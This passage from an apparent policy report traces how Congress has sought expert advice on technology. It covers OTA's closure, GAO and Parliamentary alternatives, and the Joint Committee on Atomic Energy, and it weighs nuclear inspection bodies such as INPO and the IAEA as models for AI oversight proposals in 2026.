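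The charge of partisanship centred on missile defence. In 1984 an OTA paper cast doubt on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis, and experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. Gibbons asked three outside analysts to review it. They commended the paper and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage said they too were unsympathetic to missile defence. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic representative, later said that OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. Heritage nevertheless judged OTA's quality controls as careful as those of its sister agencies.

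The board's even split could not fully protect OTA from this suspicion. Democrats chaired every House committee during OTA's first twenty years, so the House requests came from Democrats, and even a scrupulous study could seem partisan because one party had chosen its subject.

Defenders claimed that OTA had saved far more money than it cost. Grassley credited it with saving $368 million on a computer purchase by the Social Security Administration and with helping to save $60 billion on synthetic fuels. Such figures probably overstate OTA's contribution, since Congress had other reasons to doubt an expensive fuel programme. Some Democrats also voted to close it, and Senator Harry Reid called it a luxury.

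Graves and Schuman conclude that the symbolism of the cut mattered much more than any of the complaints. The best evidence is the testimony of Heritage's witness, David Mason, who told the House that OTA did "good work and useful work" and should close anyway. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, tried to save a smaller, $15 million version inside the Congressional Research Service. The Librarian of Congress, who oversees that service, opposed the move, and it failed.

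OTA was about as democratically accountable as an expert body can be. Elected members chose its director, approved its policies and saw its work, and they closed it when they no longer wanted to pay for it. But that accountability left OTA dependent on the majority party's goodwill, even when its findings embarrassed that party.

### What Congress uses instead

The GAO has taken over most of OTA's work. In 2001 Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment, and the GAO chose to assess technology for identifying travellers at the border by their physical features. It completed 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a science and technology team with 49 analysts and planned to expand it to 140. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), which favours revival, reports that the GAO said in September 2025 it had published close to 40 assessments since 2019. One from April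 2025 covered the environmental and human effects of generative AI.

The GAO also publishes two-page explainers called Spotlights, including one on AI agents in September 2025. Since November 2024, it has issued a series on emerging technologies that could affect Americans within ten years. These papers are useful to an aide who has an afternoon to prepare for a hearing, but two pages is too little space to compare competing policies in detail.

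The president appoints the comptroller general, who runs the GAO for a single 15-year term, with advice from a congressional commission and confirmation by the Senate. This arrangement insulates the science team from changes of party control, but the team has no bipartisan board of its own, and the GAO is open to budget cuts. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's funding by 49%. Gene Dodaro, then comptroller general, warned that the agency would have to stop technical assistance to Congress and reduce its investment in science. The final budget that November left the GAO's funding roughly unchanged.

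Every member of Congress can use the Congressional Research Service, which was not true of OTA. The service had 543 employees in the 2019 fiscal year, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*, but they cover subjects from farm subsidies to treaties. They mostly summarise existing research and do not run long studies with outside panels.

The service has adopted AI slowly in its own work. In March 2026 the acting Librarian of Congress asked for $5.4 million for an AI system that could work with confidential congressional data, but told the House that the service could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson (2026), in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, called this standard impossible to meet. She said the service had tested AI for years to summarise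 bills and still had a backlog of thousands.

Fellowships put specialists into congressional offices, usually for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has placed technologists there since 2016. A fellow can read a draft bill overnight and tell a senator privately that a clause makes no technical sense, which no published report can do. But fellows leave just as they have learned how Congress works, and organisations outside Congress pay most of their salaries. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which has placed AI fellows in congressional offices, has received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with its own views on AI risk. Fellows may well give impartial advice, but voters cannot easily see who pays for it.

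### Britain and the European Parliament

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has advised both houses of Parliament since 1989. It is much smaller than OTA was, and doctoral students on placements of about three months write many of its papers. Members of both houses sit on its board with outside scientists. Its standard product is a four-page briefing that draws on published research and interviews and is reviewed by outside experts. In January 2025 POST published two such briefings on AI in mental health care, one on how services might use AI and the other on ethics and regulation.

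POST's format is a useful compromise between an OTA assessment and a GAO Spotlight. Its papers take a few months to produce, which is long enough to consult people who disagree, and a legislator can read one in a single sitting. POST has also lasted longer than OTA did, perhaps because short background papers are less likely to anger a government than a long study of a weapon it favours.

The European Parliament has a panel of its own members to assess technology, known as STOA after its original name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. The Parliament's committees supply the members, who choose subjects and commission studies from outside researchers through a small secretariat. STOA published studies on AI ethics and on data protection in AI systems in 2020, the year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. But this system works only if the panel chooses the right subjects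 years ahead, and neither study could have prepared legislators for the general-purpose models that forced a late rewrite of the Act.

### Plans to revive the office

Congress ended OTA's funding but left its founding act in place, so it would need only to provide money and appoint a board to restart the office. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum. Adjusted for inflation, that is less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget, so a revived office would have to start with far fewer people or subjects.

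A companion bill would rename the office and update its methods. Its House version had 51 co-sponsors when Mark Takano, a California Democrat, first introduced it in 2019, then 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after that. Only one co-sponsor across the three Congresses was a Republican. The Democrats' victories in November 2026 improved the bill's chances, but a revival would still need some Republican support. The R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress* describes conservatives' lingering doubts about OTA's methods and political baggage. If only Democrats supported a revival, the new office could also be defunded, as the original was, when control of Congress next changes.

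Graves and Schuman propose that the GAO keep most long assessments, especially of federal programmes, while a smaller new office watches emerging technologies and responds faster. They would also make the new office easier for ordinary members of Congress to use, which might give it more defenders. The plan makes sense if the new office does different work from the GAO. Otherwise it would invite the charge of duplication that helped to close OTA.

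POPVOX Foundation, a non-profit that trains congressional staff to use AI, made a different proposal in February 2026. It called for an independent House office, the Congressional Capacity and Technology Office, with an initial team of six who would train members and staff, hold office hours and write practical guides to approved AI tools. Wilson, who works for POPVOX, asked appropriators for $1 million to start the office. She says that staff at every training session she has given on Capitol Hill feel behind and unsure what the rules allow.

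Such an office would help with a different problem than OTA did. An aide who learns to summarise 300 pages of testimony with an AI tool may have more time for the substance of a bill, and lack of time is a major reason for Congress's weak absorptive capacity. But the office would not judge whether a developer's safety claims are true, and an aide who relies on a company's AI tool to understand a bill about that company needs an independent way to check the answer. At $1 million, the proposal is cheap enough to try, but it should not count as a replacement for OTA.

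### Long studies of a fast-moving field

If OTA took 18 months to assess what the best AI models can do, its report would be out of date on publication. At the pace of autumn 2026, developers would release about a hundred more models in that time, and the test results would describe products that few people still used.

Other questions about AI change more slowly. OTA's arithmetic about false accusations held for any make of polygraph, and it applies equally to an AI system that scans millions of conversations for the few users who are planning an attack. A careful study of who should pay when an AI agent causes damage, or of what evidence a developer should have to produce before a release, could also stay useful for years. Congress could commission long studies of such questions and get its facts about current models from short, frequently updated papers. An office can also report in stages,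 as OTA did with the lie-detector study, when the committee heard the main findings in time to act on them.

POST's briefings and the GAO's Spotlights are quick to produce, but they draw largely on what companies and researchers are willing to share, and a summary of a developer's published tests is no more reliable than the tests. OTA's founding act could partly solve this problem because it authorises the board to subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, a power that would return if Congress appointed a new board. Legislators on the board could then demand a developer's internal safety results if the majority included at least one member of each party.

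## A congressional committee for atomic energy, and one for AI

OTA could inform legislators but had no power to write laws. An older body inside Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, had both technical knowledge and legislative power. From 1946 to 1977 it handled the main bills on nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and oversaw the agency that built the bombs and licensed the reactors. Some senators now want something similar for AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) of Michigan wrote in December that Congress should create a joint committee on AI, as it did for nuclear energy in the 1940s.

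### Eighteen members with access to the secrets

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic energy under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The president appointed its five commissioners, and the Senate confirmed them. The government owned all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and the act made most information about producing or using it secret. Few legislators could have understood the AEC's work, and even fewer saw its documents.

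Congress responded by giving a few of its members access. The Joint Committee had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. Both chambers had to refer any bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy to the committee. It could also send bills to both floors, whereas today's joint committees, such as the Joint Economic Committee, can only study and recommend. Because the same people wrote the House and Senate versions of a bill, the two chambers seldom had many differences to reconcile.

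The act also required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. Most committees have to ask what an agency is doing, but the AEC had to volunteer the information while the committee could still influence a decision. A 1954 law extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work. It also required the president to send the committee agreements on sharing nuclear technology with other countries 30 days before they took effect. From the mid-1950s, the AEC needed the committee's authorisation for new construction, and from the 1960s it needed authorisation for the rest of its budget too.

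The committee hired its own specialists and drew on consultants from the national laboratories. Its members also served for a long time. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat who had run a men's clothing shop, joined at the start and stayed until he retired from Congress in 1974. By then he had studied reactors and bombs longer than most of the officials who testified to him.

Harold Green, a former Atomic Energy Commission lawyer, and the political scientist Alan Rosenthal judged the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy probably the most powerful committee in the history of Congress. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), they argue that it had gone well beyond oversight and was helping to make executive decisions. It pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb and protected the nuclear submarine programme from sceptics in the Navy. Other legislators rarely challenged its bills because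 they lacked the information they needed.

The committee's members had access and expertise that ordinary legislators lacked, and this sometimes made the country safer. In late 1960, several members toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by a single young American sentry. The committee urged the new president, John F. Kennedy, to tighten control, and in 1962 he ordered locks for the weapons in Europe, as Peter Feaver recounts in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992).

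The same access created a security risk. In January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret document about the hydrogen bomb on an overnight train to Washington. The committee's staff, who were compiling a history of the programme, had sent it to him to check. The FBI never found it, according to Alex Wellerstein's *John Wheeler's H-bomb Blues* (2019).

### The reactor near Detroit

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a design meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. A small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted the previous November. In June the AEC's outside safety advisers wrote that they lacked the information to be sure the Michigan reactor could run there without endangering the public.

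The AEC wanted private companies to build reactors quickly, and it did not release the advisers' letter. The Joint Committee learned of it only because a dissenting commissioner, Thomas Murray, told Congress. The committee's chairman, Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, asked for a copy. The AEC offered him one if he kept it confidential, but he refused because he would not have been able to use it in public. In August the AEC issued the construction permit anyway. Several trade unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history of early nuclear regulation by George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker, describes these events.

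Anderson had more success in changing the rules. In 1957 Congress made the safety advisers a permanent body by law, made the AEC publish their reports on power reactors, and required a public hearing on every application to build one. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in the Michigan reactor, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt and little radiation escaped. The accident suggests that the advisers were right to want more evidence, but it does not show that Detroit came close to disaster.

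The case is the committee's best-known defence of safety, but the duty to inform failed when it mattered, and the committee had to rely on an insider who was willing to talk. Anderson's motives were mixed. He detested the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, and he and other Democrats wanted the government, not private utilities, to lead reactor construction. Committee Democrats objected to the way the AEC was promoting nuclear power but wanted more nuclear power, and that same summer they were backing a bill that would have directed the AEC to build several large reactors itself.

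### Promoting what it was supposed to watch

The 1957 law that opened up licensing also limited the industry's liability for accidents. A study for the AEC had estimated that a severe reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The law added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million, about 8% of the estimated property damage. Anderson sponsored it with Melvin Price, an Illinois Democrat on the committee.

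The law was due to expire in 1967. As Congress prepared to renew it, the AEC had scientists update the damage estimate for the much larger reactors that utilities were ordering. Drafts estimated that an accident could kill as many as 45,000 people. The AEC decided not to publish the update and told the committee, without giving figures, that damage could be substantially greater than the earlier study had found. The committee had the power to demand the figures but did not. Congress renewed the law in 1965, and the AEC released the papers only in 1973. The AEC's experts thought these worst cases very unlikely, but legislators needed to know about them when setting a limit on compensation.

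The committee favoured nuclear technology from the start, before there was a civilian industry that could have captured it. It helped sustain a nuclear-powered bomber project that cost about $1 billion before Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Several influential members represented states with big nuclear sites, including Anderson of New Mexico, which had Los Alamos, and Henry Jackson of Washington, which had the Hanford plutonium works. Staff also moved between the committee and the AEC. James Ramey, the committee's executive director, became an AEC commissioner in 1962.

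The AEC's mandate contained a similar conflict. The 1954 law allowed companies to own reactors and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. An official who delayed a reactor on safety grounds therefore set back the agency's other goal. The AEC separated its regulators from its promoters in 1961, but both still answered to the same commissioners. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50% while their workload grew by about 600%, according to Walker and Thomas Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010).

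By the early 1970s, scientists outside the government were arguing that the AEC had not shown that emergency cooling systems would work, and some of the agency's own experts shared their doubts. In 1974 Congress split the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a new energy agency took over research and weapons.

The committee soon followed. Many of its senior members had retired, and members of other committees wanted a share of energy policy. In early 1977 the House and then the Senate took away its power over bills, and a law later that year abolished it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), attribute the collapse to opponents who took their case to places the committee did not control, such as the courts, the states and rival committees. This was democratic accountability of a sort, but elected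 members took three decades to correct and then remove an overseer they no longer trusted.

### The proposals of 2026

The senators who want a committee on AI disagree about how powerful it should be. Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked party leaders to create a Senate select committee, a panel set up for a particular subject, at the start of the next Congress. He made the request after a former Anthropic researcher warned of an industry-wide race to build AI that improves itself. According to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, both parties would share the committee's membership and leadership, and it would have subpoena power. It would hold hearings on subjects ranging from national security to jobs and children's safety, then recommend legislation.

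Keith reported that the dedicated panel Ben Ray Luján called for in September would also be a bipartisan select committee. In November, John Hickenlooper suggested one with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace. It would complement existing committees, but he did not say who should sit on it. In his letter, he adds that the committee could position Democrats as the party Americans trust on AI (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026). This is a normal argument to make to fellow Democrats during a leadership contest, but a poor one to make to Republicans whose votes any bill would need.

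Chris Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers that would hear from a range of experts and develop bipartisan bills, while existing committees kept and strengthened their own oversight. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reported that he also wanted to revive OTA. The two plans would work well together, since OTA answered requests from committees and had no committee of its own with the power to act on its findings. But Chuck Schumer defeated Van Hollen for majority leader on 1 December. Twelve senators voted for Van Hollen, according to *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026).

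*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is mainly concerned with automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The think tank considers the danger urgent enough to justify a joint select committee. Slotkin wants the strongest version, a bipartisan joint committee with "full power to pass laws" and to oversee the industry. No committee can pass a law, but the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to the floors of both chambers, which is the closest thing to what she describes.

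The Senate can create a select committee by its own resolution, without the House or the president. Both chambers must agree to create a joint committee. Democrats will control both in January, so either kind of committee is possible.

Members who already oversee parts of AI policy would lose attention, witnesses and perhaps bills to a new panel. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, cites a *New York Times* report that rivalries between committees were slowing AI legislation in November. A select committee might end these rivalries or add to them.

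Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until the Democrats take over, has backed a body that would not threaten any existing committee. In July he and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced a bill to create a commission of 17 experts in fields such as philosophy, religion, medicine and technology. The bill went to Cruz's committee. The president, congressional leaders and the relevant committees would appoint the experts, who would hold public hearings, publish reports and advise Congress. The commission would have a budget of $2 million a year and would close in 2032 unless Congress renewed it.

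States Newsroom's *Bipartisan US Senate proposal on AI ethics panel good step but incomplete* (2026) gathered two academics' reactions to the proposed commission. Vardit Ravitsky, who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics, supports it but wants AI developers on it, because the other members will need someone who understands the technology. Julian Jonker of the Wharton School worries that the appointments could be partisan. He also notes that the bill concentrates on bioethics and leaves out lost jobs, deepfakes and data centres. The commission would do little about frontier AI in any case, because the bill's summary describes it as an adviser on human dignity and gives it no role in checking whether models are safe.

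Zoë Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, proposes a commission that would concentrate on regulation. Baird advised a former commerce secretary and is now a fellow at the Center for American Progress. Her commission would include the leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, along with former officials, AI developers, public-interest groups and independent experts. It would have six months to make a first report on four subjects:

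- the federal government's role and the skills it lacks;
- the duties of developers and of the businesses that use their models, and how to enforce them;
- how companies, agencies and allies should share information about risks;
- which international agreements are most urgent, including with China.

Baird wants Congress to require independent reviewers inside AI companies and government safety reviews right away, without waiting for the report. She hoped the work would be ready by spring, but a commission that Congress created in January would make its first report in July at the earliest.

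Putting committee leaders on the commission is sensible, because they could turn its advice into bills. Congress has often ignored commissions' advice about Congress itself, even when it accepted their advice about agencies. Baird cites the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a model. In 2004 that inquiry recommended a stronger intelligence committee, with a joint committee like the one for atomic energy as one option. Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies that year but never created the joint committee.

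### When companies hold the secrets

The strongest objection to the atomic precedent is that the government controlled atomic energy. The AEC held the secrets, and its laboratories employed or funded most of the experts. Congress paid for nearly all of this, so legislators could cut the budget if officials hid something. Private companies own the leading AI models and the results of their internal tests, and no federal agency knows as much about them. Baird points out that the government's main testing centre for AI is part of a standards body and is not a regulator. A new committee could order the centre to disclose everything it knew and still learn little about an unreleased model.

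Gallego's subpoena power would help, but a subpoena works best when a committee already knows what to ask for. Anderson knew to ask for the safety advisers' letter because Murray had mentioned it. Congress would need a law requiring developers to report certain facts without being asked, such as dangerous test results or plans to let AI systems run their research. The committee could draft that law, but would know little more than existing committees do until it passed.

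Nuclear power after 1954 is a closer match for AI than the bomb projects of the 1940s. Once private companies could build reactors, each had to ask the AEC for a permit and submit a safety case, which independent engineers examined. The doubts about the Michigan reactor were written down because the companies needed a permit. The nuclear comparison therefore supports licensing at least as much as a joint committee. Hickenlooper seems to want both. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he favours regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and airplanes.

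Secrecy would also be harder to justify. The Joint Committee met in private largely because it dealt with weapons, whereas many of AI developers' secrets are commercial. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who objected to Schumer's closed forums in 2023, call them a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. A committee on AI would still need some closed sessions, for instance on how a model could help someone attack a power grid. But it should be free to publish the conclusions, and Anderson set a good precedent by refusing to accept a confidential copy.

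AI is also a much broader subject than atomic energy. The Joint Committee was powerful because no other committee could claim bills that dealt mainly with atomic energy. Van Hollen notes that AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. It would therefore not be sensible to give one panel every bill that mentions AI. A committee might instead take exclusive charge of frontier developers and leave AI in hospitals, schools and banks to the members who already oversee them. That job would be smaller than the one most of the senators describe, but a specialist staff could master it.

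A committee on AI could also end up promoting the industry it oversees. AI companies hardly need Congress to build their industry, as nuclear power did in the 1950s. But Gallego wants his committee to study how the United States can set safeguards while remaining the leader in AI, which is close to the double duty of promoting and regulating nuclear power that Congress took away from the AEC. A committee worried about losing to China could come to see each safety rule as helping China.

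When the Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, it limited members to eight years, partly so that they would not grow too close to the spy agencies. The inquiry into the 2001 attacks found that the committee had lost expertise because of the limit, and the Senate dropped it in 2004. A reasonable compromise for an AI committee would be to rotate the members but keep an expert staff, and to bar those staff from working for AI developers for some years after they leave.

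## Nuclear inspection by an industry non-profit and by the IAEA

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor safety from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, American utilities founded a private organization, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), to inspect one another's plants. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that governments are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. People who want outsiders to inspect AI developers have proposed copying both organizations.

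### Why the utilities founded INPO

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, concluded that the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radiation reached the public. A similar valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The crew there recovered in time, but no clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

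President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In its report that October, the commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" while the government imposed strict rules. The utilities founded INPO two months after the report, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies.

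The utilities had a lot to lose. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts American utilities' orders for 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978, and 97 cancellations. Slower growth in electricity demand explains many of the cancellations, but another accident could have finished the industry. The public and the regulator were likely to punish every utility for the mistakes of the worst one. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, takes its title from this predicament.

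A shared reputation also gives companies a reason to hide damaging information. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damning facts about both companies. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, they settled abruptly because other plant owners pressed them to.

### Twenty inspectors, two weeks

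An INPO team has about 20 members. In 2010 a third of them were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were specialists who joined for a single visit and could not come from the company being inspected. A team inspected each site every two years.

*Observation of INPO Evaluation Process at Point Beach Nuclear Plant* (Polich, 1991) describes how an INPO team, accompanied by an NRC engineer, inspected the Wisconsin plant in September 1990. Before the visit, the inspectors studied the plant's operating record and earlier findings, and drew up a plan for each area, such as maintenance or radiation protection. On site, they followed jobs from start to finish, interviewed workers and managers, and walked through the whole plant. They wrote each defect on a blue card. They then gave plant staff a sample of 25 to 75 cards and asked which defects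 they already knew about, to test whether the plant's staff could find its faults themselves.

When INPO inspectors saw someone break a procedure, they usually kept quiet for a day or two to learn whether it was a habit or a lapse, unless there was imminent danger. NRC inspectors would have spoken up during the job. The INPO team met every evening to compare notes. INPO managers in Atlanta then decided which observations were serious enough to become findings, and a senior INPO executive presented the results to the utility's leaders about two weeks after the visit. The utility had to respond to each finding and report its progress twice before the next evaluation.

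INPO also grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, slightly more had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. At an annual conference, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose plant has a 4 must then explain it to the others. At the larger conference dinner, INPO names only the plants with a 1, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

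Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, charges lower premiums for plants with better INPO grades. It covers damage to the plants and the cost of interruptions. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office but cannot take copies. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and as of 2011 none had tried.

INPO cannot fine a utility or take away its licence, but the NRC can order a utility to shut down a reactor. The two organisations meet four times a year, and INPO notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants.

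The utilities control INPO. They pay for it according to how many reactors they own, and their chief executives sit on its board. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, and it matches industry salaries, so it can hire experts whom a government agency would struggle to afford. Outsiders have real power only over its accreditation of training programmes. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026) reports that three of the five members of each accrediting panel come from outside the nuclear utilities, and that the NRC nominates some of the candidates INPO chooses from.

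### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found performance declining at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by Philadelphia Electric, and told the company's chief executive, James Everett. A year later they rated the plant 5. The rating improved to 4 in late 1986. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after reports that its operators were sleeping on shift.

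In the company's own interviews, which it was reluctant to show INPO, witnesses described a breakdown of discipline across all shifts, including video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO's president, Zack Pate, listed these findings in a letter to the company's board on 11 January 1988. The company's chief operating officer, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC.

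Managers had at first blamed the operators. In September 1987 the NRC's chairman rebuked the managers at a public meeting, in what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing I've ever heard him give", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO graded the plant 5 again that month. In his letter, Pate complained that the operators and plant manager had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters had been held to account. He called for major changes at the top and asked the company to send copies of the letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Everett and Austin lost their jobs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says that INPO forced them out by leaking damaging information to the NRC, but Pate had openly asked the company to send the NRC his letter.

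The oil-spill commission treats this case as the moment when INPO proved its power. But that took INPO more than three years, and Philadelphia Electric's leaders could ignore it for the first two. The plant was still allowed to run for almost 15 months after INPO first graded it 5, a grade that the commission says now triggers a shutdown. INPO had correctly diagnosed bad management, but the NRC stopped the reactors only after six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, reported those operators. Philadelphia Electric then needed the NRC's permission to restart, and INPO's opinion became much harder to ignore.

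### A hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck open in 1977, found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the operators would have depended on emergency cooling to prevent a meltdown.

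There had been signs for years. Rust kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors, and a photograph from the refuelling in 2000 showed reddish deposits running down the lid. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors at the plant recognised the danger. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the plant to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks, but it let the owner, FirstEnergy, keep it running until February. The Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified the problem. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million and acknowledged that prosecutors could prove its employees had misled the NRC.

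A weakness in INPO's method may help explain the failure. Polich had noted at Point Beach that inspectors expected problems to emerge from the work they watched, and had no way to ensure they covered every objective. Watching people work is a good way to find poor habits, but it is less likely to reveal corrosion under the insulation on a reactor lid. INPO's grades also gave too little warning. INPO gave no site a 5 between the late 1980s and 2010, so Davis-Besse cannot have had one while acid was corroding its reactor.

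A second inspector adds less protection if both inspectors rely on the same company for information. After the discovery, INPO sent the industry a report on the case, and in 2004 it published principles for a strong safety culture.

### Better numbers, uncertain credit

American reactors improved after 1979. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* gives figures that INPO's then president presented to the oil-spill commission in 2010. A typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum annual output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year at each reactor to none. Workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

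It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every utility with a reactor joined, so there are no similar American plants outside it for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and ProPublica reports that many experts attribute the country's record since 1979 to rigorous regulation and an intense safety culture. Ownership changed too. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that deregulation and mergers were associated with a 10% rise in reactors' operating efficiency, mostly because outages were fewer and shorter.

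A 1998 modelling study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). This is plausible, since INPO spreads lessons that a utility with one or two reactors would learn slowly on its own. But output is weak evidence about rare disasters, because a reactor can produce electricity steadily while acid corrodes its lid.

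### Grades the public cannot see

INPO's defenders say that confidentiality makes people candid. A plant manager who expects an inspector's notes to be published will probably say less. INPO also removes plants' names when it circulates lessons to the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants with too little rigour and questioned whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial.

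Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project sued for INPO reports in the NRC's files. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against it, holding that the government could withhold commercial information that a company had volunteered and would not normally publish. The court reasoned that companies might otherwise stop volunteering it. The ruling helps regulators get information from companies but keeps voters from checking it.

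The grades sometimes become public. In a notice to its members, IBEW Local 97 (2021), a trade union at the Nine Mile Point plant in New York, reported that the site had a grade of 2 and hoped for a 1. People who live near the plant have no right to know its grade.

This secrecy matters more if the government relies on INPO. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer NRC inspections. Nieh previously worked at INPO on loan from a utility, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. He therefore knows how good INPO's inspectors are, but he also has ties to the organisation.

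### How the IAEA accounts for plutonium

The IAEA's checks, known as safeguards, are closer to an auditor's stocktaking. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA verify it. The agency's thresholds, called significant quantities, are the approximate amounts from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. They are 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of such an amount within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, and within three months if it is in spent fuel.

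The basic calculation is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 108 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for, and they must find out whether the cause is measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft.

At large plants, measurement errors can exceed the threshold. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that a plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than expected from its records. Officials blamed mistaken estimates and losses in waste. Because of such uncertainty, the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and unannounced visits.

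IAEA inspectors originally concentrated on sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had hidden much of a weapons programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting, so the agency drafted an Additional Protocol in 1997. States can choose whether to accept it. In those that do, inspectors can also visit places that haven't been declared, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that reveal traces of nuclear material.

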